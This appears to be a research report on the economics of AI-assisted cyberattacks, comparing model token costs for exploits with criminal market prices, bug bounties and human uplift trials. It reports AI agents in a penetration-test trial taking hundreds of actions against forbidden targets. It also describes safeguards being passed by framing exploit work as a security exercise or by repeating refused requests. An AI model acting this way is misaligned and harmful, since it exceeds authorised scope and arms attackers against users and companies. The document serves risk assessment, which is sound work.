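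Mythos Preview was also more consistent than Opus 4.8. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts per Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview caused the right crash every time for seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. Consistency saves an attacker money because failed attempts also have to be paid for.

The 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total at Anthropic's prices, or $120 each. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The saving depends on whom the model replaces. If one of these exploits would have taken a specialist a month, the model cuts the cost by 95 percent for an employer that pays $500,000 a year, as in DeepMind's survey, and by about half for a gang that pays its programmer $50,000 a year.

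Nobody knows how long a specialist would have needed, because the study had no human participants. Xiao and colleagues refer instead to past attacks. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 disclosed flaws. Xiao and colleagues also mention WannaCry, which struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix. It is a poor example because it used an exploit that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency, so nobody needed those 59 days to work out the exploit from the fix. More generally, the time between a fix and an attack includes days on which nobody was working on the exploit, so it can't simply be converted into wages.

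The saving in time is easier to establish than the saving in money, and may be worth more to the attacker. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. For the fixes in the study, Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release the updated browser after publishing a fix. An attacker who needs a month to write an exploit will be too late to reach most Firefox users, however little the work costs, while one who needs a day has almost all of them as potential targets. In the profit equation, speed raises n, the number of targets, as well as lowering F, the fixed cost. The gap is shorter for Windows, but Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses still typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 percent of a company's devices, and doesn't force them to restart until day 11.

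Xiao and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that a lone operator can now turn a month of fixes into working exploits in one afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and "with no specialized expertise". The Windows crashes fit that time and budget, at six hours and $2,200. But 13 of the 21 Windows flaws yielded no full exploit, the exploits for the other eight cost $15,700 in total, and the Firefox exploits took longer than an afternoon. The claim about expertise may well be right, since the models worked without human help once a run had started. However, the people who prepared those runs were among the most experienced researchers in the field, and no beginner tried to prepare one.

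The exploits in the study were also only parts of an attack. The Firefox tests ran on the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other protections. All 21 Windows flaws were useful only to someone who could already run programs on the victim's machine, so an attacker would have to get in some other way first.

### Other evidence on exploit writing

Anthropic had reported a similar jump a month earlier in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which tested Mythos Preview on three benchmarks, two of them led by university researchers. ExploitBench has 41 old flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Across all its runs, Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run its own code in the engine. No other model did this even once under the same conditions. ExploitGym has 898 flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview exploited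 the intended flaw in 157 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 15, with a limit of two hours per task and some of the usual protections switched off.

Researchers outside the company agree about the size of the jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were too easy. Both models scored close to the maximum, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. Only harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed the gap.

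ExploitBench also found that Mythos Preview produced an exploit for one V8 flaw that worked almost always, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Greater reliability raises p, the chance of success in the profit equation, for every victim. A calculation that includes only the cost of producing the exploit omits this gain.

The third set of tests, SCONE-bench, measures simulated revenue. Its updated version has 12 smart contracts that real attackers had robbed since the start of 2026. Mythos Preview found a way to rob all 12 and would have taken $35 million, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. Smart contracts are unusual because the exploit itself moves the money. The attacker has no malware to deliver and no victim to bargain with, so a cheaper exploit makes nearly the whole attack cheaper, though the thief still has to launder the proceeds. But $35 million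 is a poor guide to what an attacker could earn, because the test used only contracts already known to be vulnerable and to hold money. In the earlier test of 2,849 contracts without known flaws, GPT-5 barely covered its costs.

### The same work with an open-weight model

Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, so its prices show what an attack would have cost most criminals if they could have used it. Cheng and colleagues expected similarly capable models to become widely available within six to twelve months. Four months later, another Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that Z.ai's open-weight model could also build complete exploits on its own.

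Epoch AI then measured what this costs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which researchers had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox from the position of an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users. The researchers gave the model a Firefox release and only the information public on its release date. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from any visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the small files that keep people logged in to websites.

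GLM-5.3 exploited all six Firefox releases that Mozilla put out between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Unlike Anthropic's Firefox exploits, its exploits had to work against the complete browser, including its protections. Neither Z.ai nor the other companies that gave the researchers access to the model blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, and a criminal could do the same.

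The $1,000 figure partly reflects a flaw that has since been fixed. To attack the most recent releases, the model had to combine a flaw revealed by the published fixes with a second, undisclosed one. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds that the model rediscovered this second flaw in every attempt. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, and they have not shown that anyone can exploit version 159 in the same way.

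Firefox exploits of this kind also expire quickly. The six releases came out over about 39 days, or one every six and a half days. An attacker who started on release day and used the full 48 hours would have had four or five days, on average, before the next release, plus however long users took to install it. At that pace, a working exploit for every release would cost about $56,000 a year, assuming the model kept succeeding. So although an exploit is a fixed cost within one campaign, it becomes a recurring expense for a gang that keeps operating.

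The same approach failed on Chrome after the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from another Chinese lab, might succeed. The failure still limits how the $1,000 figure can be used, because attackers don't know in advance which programs they can exploit and must also pay for failed attempts. Chrome has far more users than Firefox, and the experiment shows only that $100,000 was not enough to produce a comparable Chrome exploit with this model and set-up.

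The price of the same work also varies by model. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both solved reliably, and the cost per task ranged from about $15 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 28 cents with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

### What these prices leave out

The figures of $1,000 and $2,000 cover the use of the model and little else, as the next table shows.

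| Cost | Windows exploits (Xiao and colleagues) | Firefox exploits (Ament and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | $15,700 for eight | About $1,000 per release |
| Building and testing the set-up | No figure | Most of a total above $100,000 |
| Researchers' labour | No figure | No figure |
| Finding and reaching victims | Not part of the test | Not part of the test |
| Avoiding detection | Not part of the test | Not part of the test |
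| Turning access into money | Not part of the test | Not part of the test |

The largest known omission is the cost of the set-up. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and the experiments needed to build a realistic offline environment. That is about $17,000 per exploit across the six releases. If the same set-up worked for 50 releases, the average would fall below $3,000.

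Which of these figures applies depends on the attacker. A gang starting from nothing would pay something like the first, or perhaps less, since the researchers were also paying to find out what was possible. A gang that copies someone else's set-up would pay little more than $1,000. Part of the barrier is therefore the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, runs it and checks its results. Someone could remove that part overnight by posting a good harness online, and a lab can't prevent this by withholding its next model.

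Neither study included the cost of the time people spent designing the tests, fixing the environment when it broke and deciding what to try next. A few weeks of this work by a team of well-paid researchers could easily cost more than all the tokens. A criminal's time may be cheaper, but a less skilled criminal would need more of it.

An attacker also has costs after developing the exploit. The web page in Epoch AI's experiment harms nobody until a Firefox user opens it, so the attacker has to bring people there. Suppose this costs 50 cents per visitor. With 20,000 visitors, delivery costs $10,000, ten times as much as the exploit, and a free exploit would lower the total by only 9 percent. Some visitors will have updated their browsers, and security companies may notice the page and block it. The attacker also has to turn stolen files and passwords into money. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge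 that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take time and resources. They argue that exploit development has historically been the step that depended most on scarce expertise, which is plausible and fits DeepMind's finding about weaponization. But if that step is now cheap, the number of worthwhile attacks depends on the other steps, which the two studies didn't measure.

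Tests of whole attacks give some idea of how well AI can handle the other stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but never finished the other ten. A model that can produce a browser exploit for $1,000 may still need a skilled person to steer the rest of the operation, and that person's wages may cost more than the exploit.

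Researchers could measure these stages too. A test could record how much it costs to use a model to find a thousand companies that run a vulnerable program, or to stay unnoticed on a monitored network for a week. Rodriguez and colleagues complained in 2025 that tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and maintaining access. Researchers could also check some of the missing costs against the market prices of exploits and stolen passwords.

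### Phishing and the case for economic measures

Phishing shows how researchers can misjudge a risk when they study an ability without asking whether it was a bottleneck. Language models write fluent, personal emails for almost nothing. Yet *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found no wave of AI-written phishing after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though many people expected one. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a gradual increase until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the end of Freenom, a programme that had given away web addresses.

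If the loss of free addresses reduced phishing and free text did not visibly increase it, then writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers don't waste time on those who would become suspicious later. A more convincing email could make such a scammer spend more time on each successful fraud, because more of the replies would lead nowhere.

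This evidence is limited because the figures end in 2024, and criminals may have adopted the new tools slowly. Counts of attacks also can't show whether each attack became more profitable. If an email fools twice as many people, p doubles but the number of attacks stays the same. Still, the case is a good reason to doubt any forecast of more attacks that is based only on what a model can do.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda ran a small test to show why an AI assistant's capability and willingness to help attackers aren't enough to judge the risk it poses. They wrote 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask an assistant in the middle of an operation. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models at the time, agreed to answer at least 90 percent of them, with accuracy ranging from 33 to 55 percent. The researchers rated the risk as only moderate because the assistants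 mainly sped up known methods for people who already had some skill. They neither made attacks much cheaper nor let anyone attack many more victims at once.

They recommend that developers of cyber tests report costs and compare models with a baseline. For example, they cite a 2024 analysis by the research organisation METR, which found that AI agents cost about one thirtieth as much as people on tasks both could complete. A skilled person took more than two hours to debug one piece of software, which an AI agent did for less than $2 of computing.

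The 2026 studies follow the first half of this recommendation much better than the second. Anthropic and Epoch AI both published what their successful exploits cost, and Epoch AI also published what it spent on its failed attempt. Neither had a human specialist try to exploit the same flaws, with or without older tools. Their figures therefore show that the exploit stage is now cheap, but the rough historical comparison is the only evidence of how much cheaper it has become.

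Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so it may be better to test models broadly and treat the results as an early warning, whether or not anyone could profit from the ability yet. They concede that their list of risk factors is probably incomplete, but reply that researchers can't study everything and have to set priorities. The history of exploit writing supports the objection. In DeepMind's 2025 test, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on about 6 percent of attempts at exploiting flaws, and an economist would reasonably have concluded that attackers had little use for it. By October 2026, anyone could download a model that exploited six Firefox releases in a row. A lab that had dropped exploit tests as commercially irrelevant in 2025 would have had very little time to notice its mistake.

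## What prices in cybercrime markets show

Since nobody has timed a human specialist on the same exploits, market prices are another way to estimate how much AI saves an attacker. Criminals and governments buy many of the things an attack requires, and an attacker who could have rented a tool for $350 saves at most $350 by having a model build it.

### Make or buy

Let b be the price of a tool, h the cost of making it without AI, and a the cost of making it with AI. An attacker who can choose freely takes the cheapest option, so

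saving from AI = min(b, h) − a

or zero if a is the largest of the three or lies between the other two. Suppose a programmer would charge $20,000 to build a tool, a criminal supplier rents it out for $800, and a model can build it for $500. Compared with the programmer, the model looks $19,500 cheaper. But the attacker would have rented the tool, so the real saving is $300.

The cap applies only to attackers who can buy the tool. Some exploit brokers sell only to governments, and a beginner without criminal contacts may never find an honest seller. Attackers who can't buy the tool have to make it themselves or give up, and a model may help them far more than the market price suggests. Suppliers can also use AI, and if they cut their prices as a result, their customers benefit without using a model themselves.

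### Goods that were already cheap

Phishing kits are cheap. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes one that let unskilled criminals get past multifactor authentication, the extra code or prompt that follows a password. The kit passed whatever the victim typed to the real website and stole the session cookie that keeps the user logged in. Prices started at $120 for ten days or $350 for a month. A rival kit cost $355 for 30 days and $999 for 90, according to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that helped shut the kit down in 2025.

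If a model wrote an equally good kit for free, the customer would save about $350 a month. But that kit would soon become outdated, because the subscription also paid for upkeep. The operators typically replaced the web addresses of their phishing pages every one to three days and kept changing the pages to evade security scanners. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) explains that customers relied on other services for the rest of the attack, such as mass email, hosting and making money from the stolen accounts.

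Official sources give a better idea of the supply of stolen credentials than of their price. The Justice Department reports that the FBI identified at least 1.7 million cases in which criminals used a single program, LummaC2, to steal logins and similar data. Stealing passwords can be cheap without AI. The conventional scanner in the Enron experiment found them for less than a cent each. A model might still help an attacker work out which accounts are worth using.

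Criminals can also buy access to a company that someone else has already breached, from sellers called initial access brokers. The average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ cited in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The median ransom in 2025 was almost $60,000, enough to buy access to about 135 companies at the 2026 average price.

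The totals support the same conclusion. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) traced $820 million in cryptocurrency to ransomware attackers in 2025 but only $14 million to access brokers. If AI had made all of that access free, the buyers would have saved less than 2 percent of ransomware revenue. The comparison is rough because some of the brokers' customers were not ransomware gangs, and because gangs that break in themselves use staff time that isn't recorded on a blockchain.

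AI could save attackers more money on better access. An FBI advisory reports that the developers of the Medusa ransomware offered access brokers between $100 and $1 million. According to Darkweb IQ, much of the cheap access is hard to use, while verified access with control over a whole network still sells at a premium. An attacker whose model could reliably turn a $439 foothold into full control would save the difference between the price of the foothold and the price of full control.

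### Goods that still cost a lot

A ransomware developer who takes 20 percent of a $60,000 ransom gets $12,000, which is 27 times the average price of access. If developers had taken 20 percent of every ransom in 2025, they would have received $164 million. A gang that used a model to write its ransomware could keep this money, but it would lose the developer's other services. Medusa's developers, for example, negotiate the ransoms themselves. The gang would also have to pay for its software even if no victim paid a ransom. Chainalysis says some groups were trying out AI negotiators in mid-2025, so models may eventually replace more of these services.

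The highest prices are for zero-day exploits. *Edge Under Siege*, by the security company TrendAI, compiled price lists that were public in early 2026, including one from a broker in the United Arab Emirates that supplies institutional clients. TrendAI also runs hacking contests whose winners report the flaws they find to the software's makers. The table compares the broker's offers with contest prizes from 2023 and 2024.

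| Exploit | Broker's offer | Contest prize |
|---|---|---|
| Phone, full control | $5–7 million | $150,000–250,000 |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million | $85,000–200,000 |
| Firefox | $300,000 | $85,000–200,000 |
| Windows, from limited rights to more control | $100,000 | $30,000–90,000 |
| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000–25,000 |

The broker offers these sums to researchers, and its clients presumably pay more. A government could therefore save at least several million dollars on a phone exploit. It could save much less on an exploit against company firewalls, for which the broker offers about $100,000. TrendAI considers firewall exploits underpriced because attackers have used a single one on hundreds of victims. A $100,000 exploit used on 300 victims costs about $333 per victim.

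An ordinary gang probably can't buy from such a broker, but it usually doesn't need to, because a stolen password or a $439 foothold may be enough to get into a company. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* argues that attackers choose the cheapest reliable path to their goal, so making flaws cheaper to find does not directly lead to more attacks. Exploits are still a common way in. The paper cites Verizon's 2025 figures, in which exploits started 20 percent of breaches, and Mandiant's, in which they started 33 percent of cases with an identified cause. But many of these attacks use known flaws, for which exploits are often public and free. One security firm tracked more than 14,000 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, although such collections increasingly include AI-generated code that may not work.

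### Why a token bill is not comparable with a broker's price

Dividing the broker's price by the cost of running a model can be misleading. Live in the Future's *An AI Found a 27-Year-Old Bug That Every Human Missed* did this for Mythos Preview, comparing a $20 run with a $5 million exploit to claim a "250,000x cost compression".

The $20 is the average cost of one run in a campaign of about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. An attacker would have had to pay for the failed runs too, and using the campaign's full cost reduces the ratio from 250,000 to 250.

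Even 250 is too high, because the two sums buy different things. The $5 million buys a secret, reliable exploit that takes over a phone. The campaign searched the operating system OpenBSD, and such a search mostly produces evidence of flaws, which somebody still has to check and turn into a working attack. *Demystifying the Mythos* estimates what the checking would cost for an earlier project, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports of flaws in Firefox, 22 of them real. At half an hour to two hours per report and $100 to $250 per hour, checking all 112 reports would cost $5,600 to $56,000.

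Besides the cost of production, the paper lists the buyer's needs, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk and the available substitutes as influences on price. Comparing the broker's offers with contest prizes gives a rough idea of how much secrecy matters. By TrendAI's estimate, the broker offers 20 to 40 times as much as the contests for a phone exploit, but only two to five times as much for a home router exploit. A model can reduce the labour that goes into an exploit without making it exclusive. If the same model is available to everyone, several people may find the same flaw, and the exploit loses value as soon as one of them reports it.

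The same caution applies to the Firefox exploits that cost Epoch AI about $1,000 each. Those exploits depended on published fixes and could stop working within days, whereas the broker's $300,000 is for a flaw that nobody else knows about and may keep working for months. The 300-fold difference between the two figures is therefore not a reliable measure of the saving.

### What agents can earn from bug bounties

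Bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, are easier to interpret than broker prices because many programmes publish what they actually paid. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used bounties to estimate the value of what AI agents can do. They rebuilt 25 real open-source systems with 40 known flaws, whose finders had generally received between $40 and $30,485.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents on finding a flaw without being told what to look for, exploiting a flaw described in a full report, and fixing a flaw. The agents had up to three attempts at each task. An agent normally got credit for finding a flaw only if it wrote an exploit that worked on the vulnerable version and failed once the researchers had fixed that flaw. The researchers also repeated the search with a hint about the type of flaw.

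| Task | Token cost, all agents | Bounties earned | Counting each bounty once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | $1,175 | $9,700 | $5,825 |
| Finding a flaw with a hint | $1,048 | $18,705 | $8,830 |
| Fixing a flaw | $624 | $69,508 | $14,794 |

The last column is more realistic, since several agents often solved the same task and a company pays for a flaw only once. By that count, the agents earned about $5 for every dollar spent on finding flaws. The best of them, OpenAI's Codex running the model o3, found five of the 40 and earned $3,720 for $123 in tokens. Another agent using o3 spent $368 and found nothing, so the difference in results came from the harness.

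A bounty hunter would do worse in practice, because every system in the test contained a flaw that had already earned someone a bounty. The best agent could have scanned 30 times as much software for the same reward and still covered its token costs. Labour would be a bigger expense. Adding a system and its tasks to the benchmark took the researchers up to tens of hours. A hunter could skip much of that work, but five hours of preparation per system at $100 an hour would still come to $12,500, more than twice the $5,825.

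Bounties matter to attackers mainly because they compete with what criminals pay for flaws. The five flaws found by the best agent were worth an average of $744 each in bounties, and someone who can collect that legally has little financial reason to sell to a criminal for less. Exploits earn no bounty, but they were cheap to produce. One agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a full description of each flaw, exploited 27 of the 40 for $63 in tokens, or about $2.30 each. Models have improved a lot since this test in 2025, so these figures are more useful for showing how to compare costs and prices than for estimating what agents can earn now.

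### How far the prices can be trusted

Most figures for criminal goods are asking prices, and one unusual seller can distort an average. Rapid7, a security company, found an average price of just over $2,700 for access to breached companies in late 2024, although nearly 40 percent of the offers were between $500 and $1,000. A year later, Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) put the average at $113,275, while Darkweb IQ's average was falling over roughly the same period.

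Most of the increase Rapid7 reported comes from a change in its sample. The company added two forums, one with far higher prices than the rest. If every listing counted equally, the average asking price on that forum must have been about $260,000. The average on the other new forum was about $6,400, and two users posted 79 percent of the listings there. Among the forums Rapid7 had covered before, the average rose sixfold on one and halved on another. Rapid7 interprets the overall increase partly as a sign that brokers have become greedier and more resourceful, but the data hardly support any general trend.

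The fall in Darkweb IQ's average price could mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose brokers offer ten good accesses at $2,000 each and ten poor ones at $200 each, for an average of $1,100. If they add 80 more poor ones at $200, the average falls to $380 although no price has changed. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to AI-assisted tools, more automation and a surge in stolen credentials, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

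Fraud is another problem. In 2009, Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, two researchers at Microsoft, argued that open criminal markets resemble a used-car market full of lemons. Buyers can't inspect the goods or sue the seller, so they offer little, and people with valuable goods use them themselves or deal only with trusted partners. What remains on open sale is mostly poor or fake. In April, Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) recorded an advertisement that fits this description. The seller wanted $17,000 for exclusive rights to an exploit that supposedly gave extensive access to an iPhone's data. A genuine exploit of this kind might fetch around 300 times as much from the broker in the table.

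Fraud also raises the effective price of goods above the list price. If only one in four purchases provides usable access, a buyer of $439 listings pays an average of $1,756 for each usable one. A model that finds a way in for $1,000 would then save the attacker money, even though $1,000 is more than the list price. Haggling can lower the price below what the seller first asks.

Even genuine prices can change for reasons unrelated to the cost of production. In 2023, a Russian broker raised its top offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, citing high demand, according to SecurityWeek. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggests that better security may have pushed the price of Android exploits above that of iPhone exploits that year. Microsoft thinks a $350 phishing kit probably became popular because investigators had disrupted rival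 services. A shutdown like that could raise prices in the same month that a new model lowers suppliers' costs, so the average price might not change.

### Prices after Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

There seems to be no usable public data series on cybercrime prices after Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026 or GLM-5.3 arrived that August. Rapid7's data end in December 2025 and Darkweb IQ's in the first quarter of 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, published in mid-2026, still used the drop to $439 as its evidence of cheaper access. The FBI's August update to its Medusa advisory used findings from investigations only up to April.

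A longer price series would need careful interpretation, because Darkweb IQ's average price was already falling by about a third per year before either model existed. A price of $300 in early 2027 would only continue that trend. Supply was also erratic, with the firm counting 1,127 private offers of access in June 2025 and 460 in November.

Prices in the legal market for vulnerabilities have changed more visibly. According to *Demystifying the Mythos*, Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40 percent more than the year before, and has since revised its Android and Chrome rewards to favour the kinds of report it finds most useful now that AI is changing security research. Neither change can be traced to one model. *Demystifying the Mythos* predicts that bounty programmes will pay less for raw reports of possible flaws and more for evidence that saves the recipient work.

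Before a release, a lab could still use prices to decide which abilities to test most carefully. A model that builds phishing pages can save an established criminal only a few hundred dollars a month, so the lab should worry more about newcomers who would not otherwise have found a phishing kit. A model that could turn limited access to a network into control of it, or conduct a ransom negotiation, would replace something that criminals still pay thousands of dollars for.

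After a release, the lab would learn most from completed sales of comparable goods, such as verified administrator access to companies of similar size. It should also watch the prices of services that attackers need alongside an exploit. If exploits become cheap and more gangs can use them, rising demand may push up the price of money laundering or skilled negotiators, which would suggest that these services have become the bottleneck.

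Payments may give earlier warning than prices. Chainalysis found that ransom payments and the number of newly listed victims tended to rise about 30 days after a spike in payments to access brokers. A lab that serves a model from its own computers could use that month to tighten access, but one that has published the weights could only warn defenders.

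## What experiments with human users show

Market prices come from people who already buy and sell criminal goods. To learn whether a model would help someone who has never bought a phishing kit, researchers have to run an uplift study, in which they give the model to such people and see what they manage to do.

Researchers use a design from medicine, in which they recruit volunteers and randomly give some a model and the others only ordinary tools, usually a web browser. Both groups attempt the same tasks in the same time, and the researchers compare how many people succeed, how long they take and how good their work is. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance by already being better with computers. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies,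 seven of which concerned misuse. The studies had a median of 110 participants.

### From a success rate to a cost

Suppose novices succeed in 5 percent of attempts without a model and 20 percent with one, and an attempt takes equally long either way. The expected number of attempts per success is one divided by the success rate, so it falls from 20 to 5. More generally,

cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success

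If an attempt takes 40 hours and the novice's time is worth $25 an hour, each attempt costs $1,000 in labor. A success takes an average of 20 attempts without the model and five with it, so the labor cost per success falls from $20,000 to $5,000, plus the price of using the model. If the model also halves the time per attempt, the labor cost falls to $2,500.

The reduction in an attacker's expected attempts depends on the starting success rate as well as the gain. A rise from 60 to 75 percent is also 15 percentage points, but it only cuts the expected attempts from 1.67 to 1.33. A lab therefore can't calculate the reduction from a study that publishes only the difference between the two success rates.

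The formula also assumes that anyone who fails can try again with the same chance of success. Most trials instead measure the share of people who succeed. If 5 percent of novices succeed, each may have had a 5 percent chance, or 5 percent may have had the talent while the rest would have failed however often they tried. In the second case, retrying doesn't help a lone attacker who lacks the talent, and the model's effect is to increase the number of capable people from 50 to 200 in every 1,000 who try.

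### Trials of cyberattacks

Meta ran an early trial of its model Llama 3 405B with 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff from outside that field (*CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither group did significantly better with the model than with the internet alone. The two stages of the trial used different challenges, so a harder second challenge could have hidden some benefit. The model is also now far out of date.

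*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds.

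Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly account for them. If the 157 people were split evenly by skill and by access to AI, each of the four groups had about 39 members, and an estimate of 18 percentage points could easily be off by 20 in either direction. The reduction in attempts per success is even less certain, because it also depends on how often novices succeeded without AI. If their success rate rose from 10 to 28 percent, the expected attempts per success fell from 10 to 3.6, but if it rose from 60 to 78 percent, they fell only from 1.7 to 1.3.

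Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't statistically significant either. The figures may understate the effect, because people who could finish only with AI were probably slower than those who would have finished anyway.

AI helped novices most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If so, it mainly reduced the one-off effort of getting started, which is what keeps many would-be attackers out. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 percent of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore tested models with their public safeguards in place, and an attacker with an unrestricted open-weight model might have done better.

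*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, found a much larger effect. The researchers recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to reveal a system's weaknesses. They paired participants of similar experience and randomly gave one of each pair Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. They chose that model partly because it rarely interrupts authorised security work. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, in which only the outer section was reachable from outside. The researchers also let the agent attack the network once by itself.

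| | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Actions against forbidden targets, in total | 8 | 505 | 73 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent scored higher. Reaching the internal network is probably closest to what an attacker wants, because the valuable systems are usually there. The success rate at this rose from 15 to 65 percent, so the expected working time per success fell from about 53 hours to 12. With only 20 people in each group, the true gain could be roughly 25 to 75 percentage points, but even the low end would save a lot of working time.

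All 40 participants got into the outer network, so none were complete beginners, as some of RAND's novices were. The agent helped the typical participant more than the best ones. The median score was 56.5 with the agent and 13 without it, but the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI. The unassisted group also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with the agent found, 11 of them serious.

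IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), by contrast, reports that experienced teams in a hacking competition gained a lot from AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used agents. A beginner who can't tell a real flaw from a false alarm could well lose time using an agent. But the agents weren't randomly assigned, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in other ways.

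Who benefits from AI help affects what a lab should worry about. Helping novices adds new attackers, while helping experts lets existing attackers do more. If ten skilled gangs each work 1.4 times as fast, they can carry out as many extra attacks as four new gangs of the same skill. A lab that tests only novices would miss the extra attacks by experts.

### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

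Trials with human users matter more in biology, where there are hardly any attacks or market prices to study. Their results depend heavily on whether participants work at a computer or a laboratory bench.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with models beat the experts. This comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

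The largest trial of physical work found nothing comparable. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory run by the non-profit Active Site in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants tried to teach themselves standard techniques that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

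Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This result surprised most of the 77 forecasters and experts whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 27 percent would complete the tasks with AI and 12 percent without it. The virologists were furthest off, at 40 and 30 percent.

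AI did seem to help with parts of the work. More people in the group with AI completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

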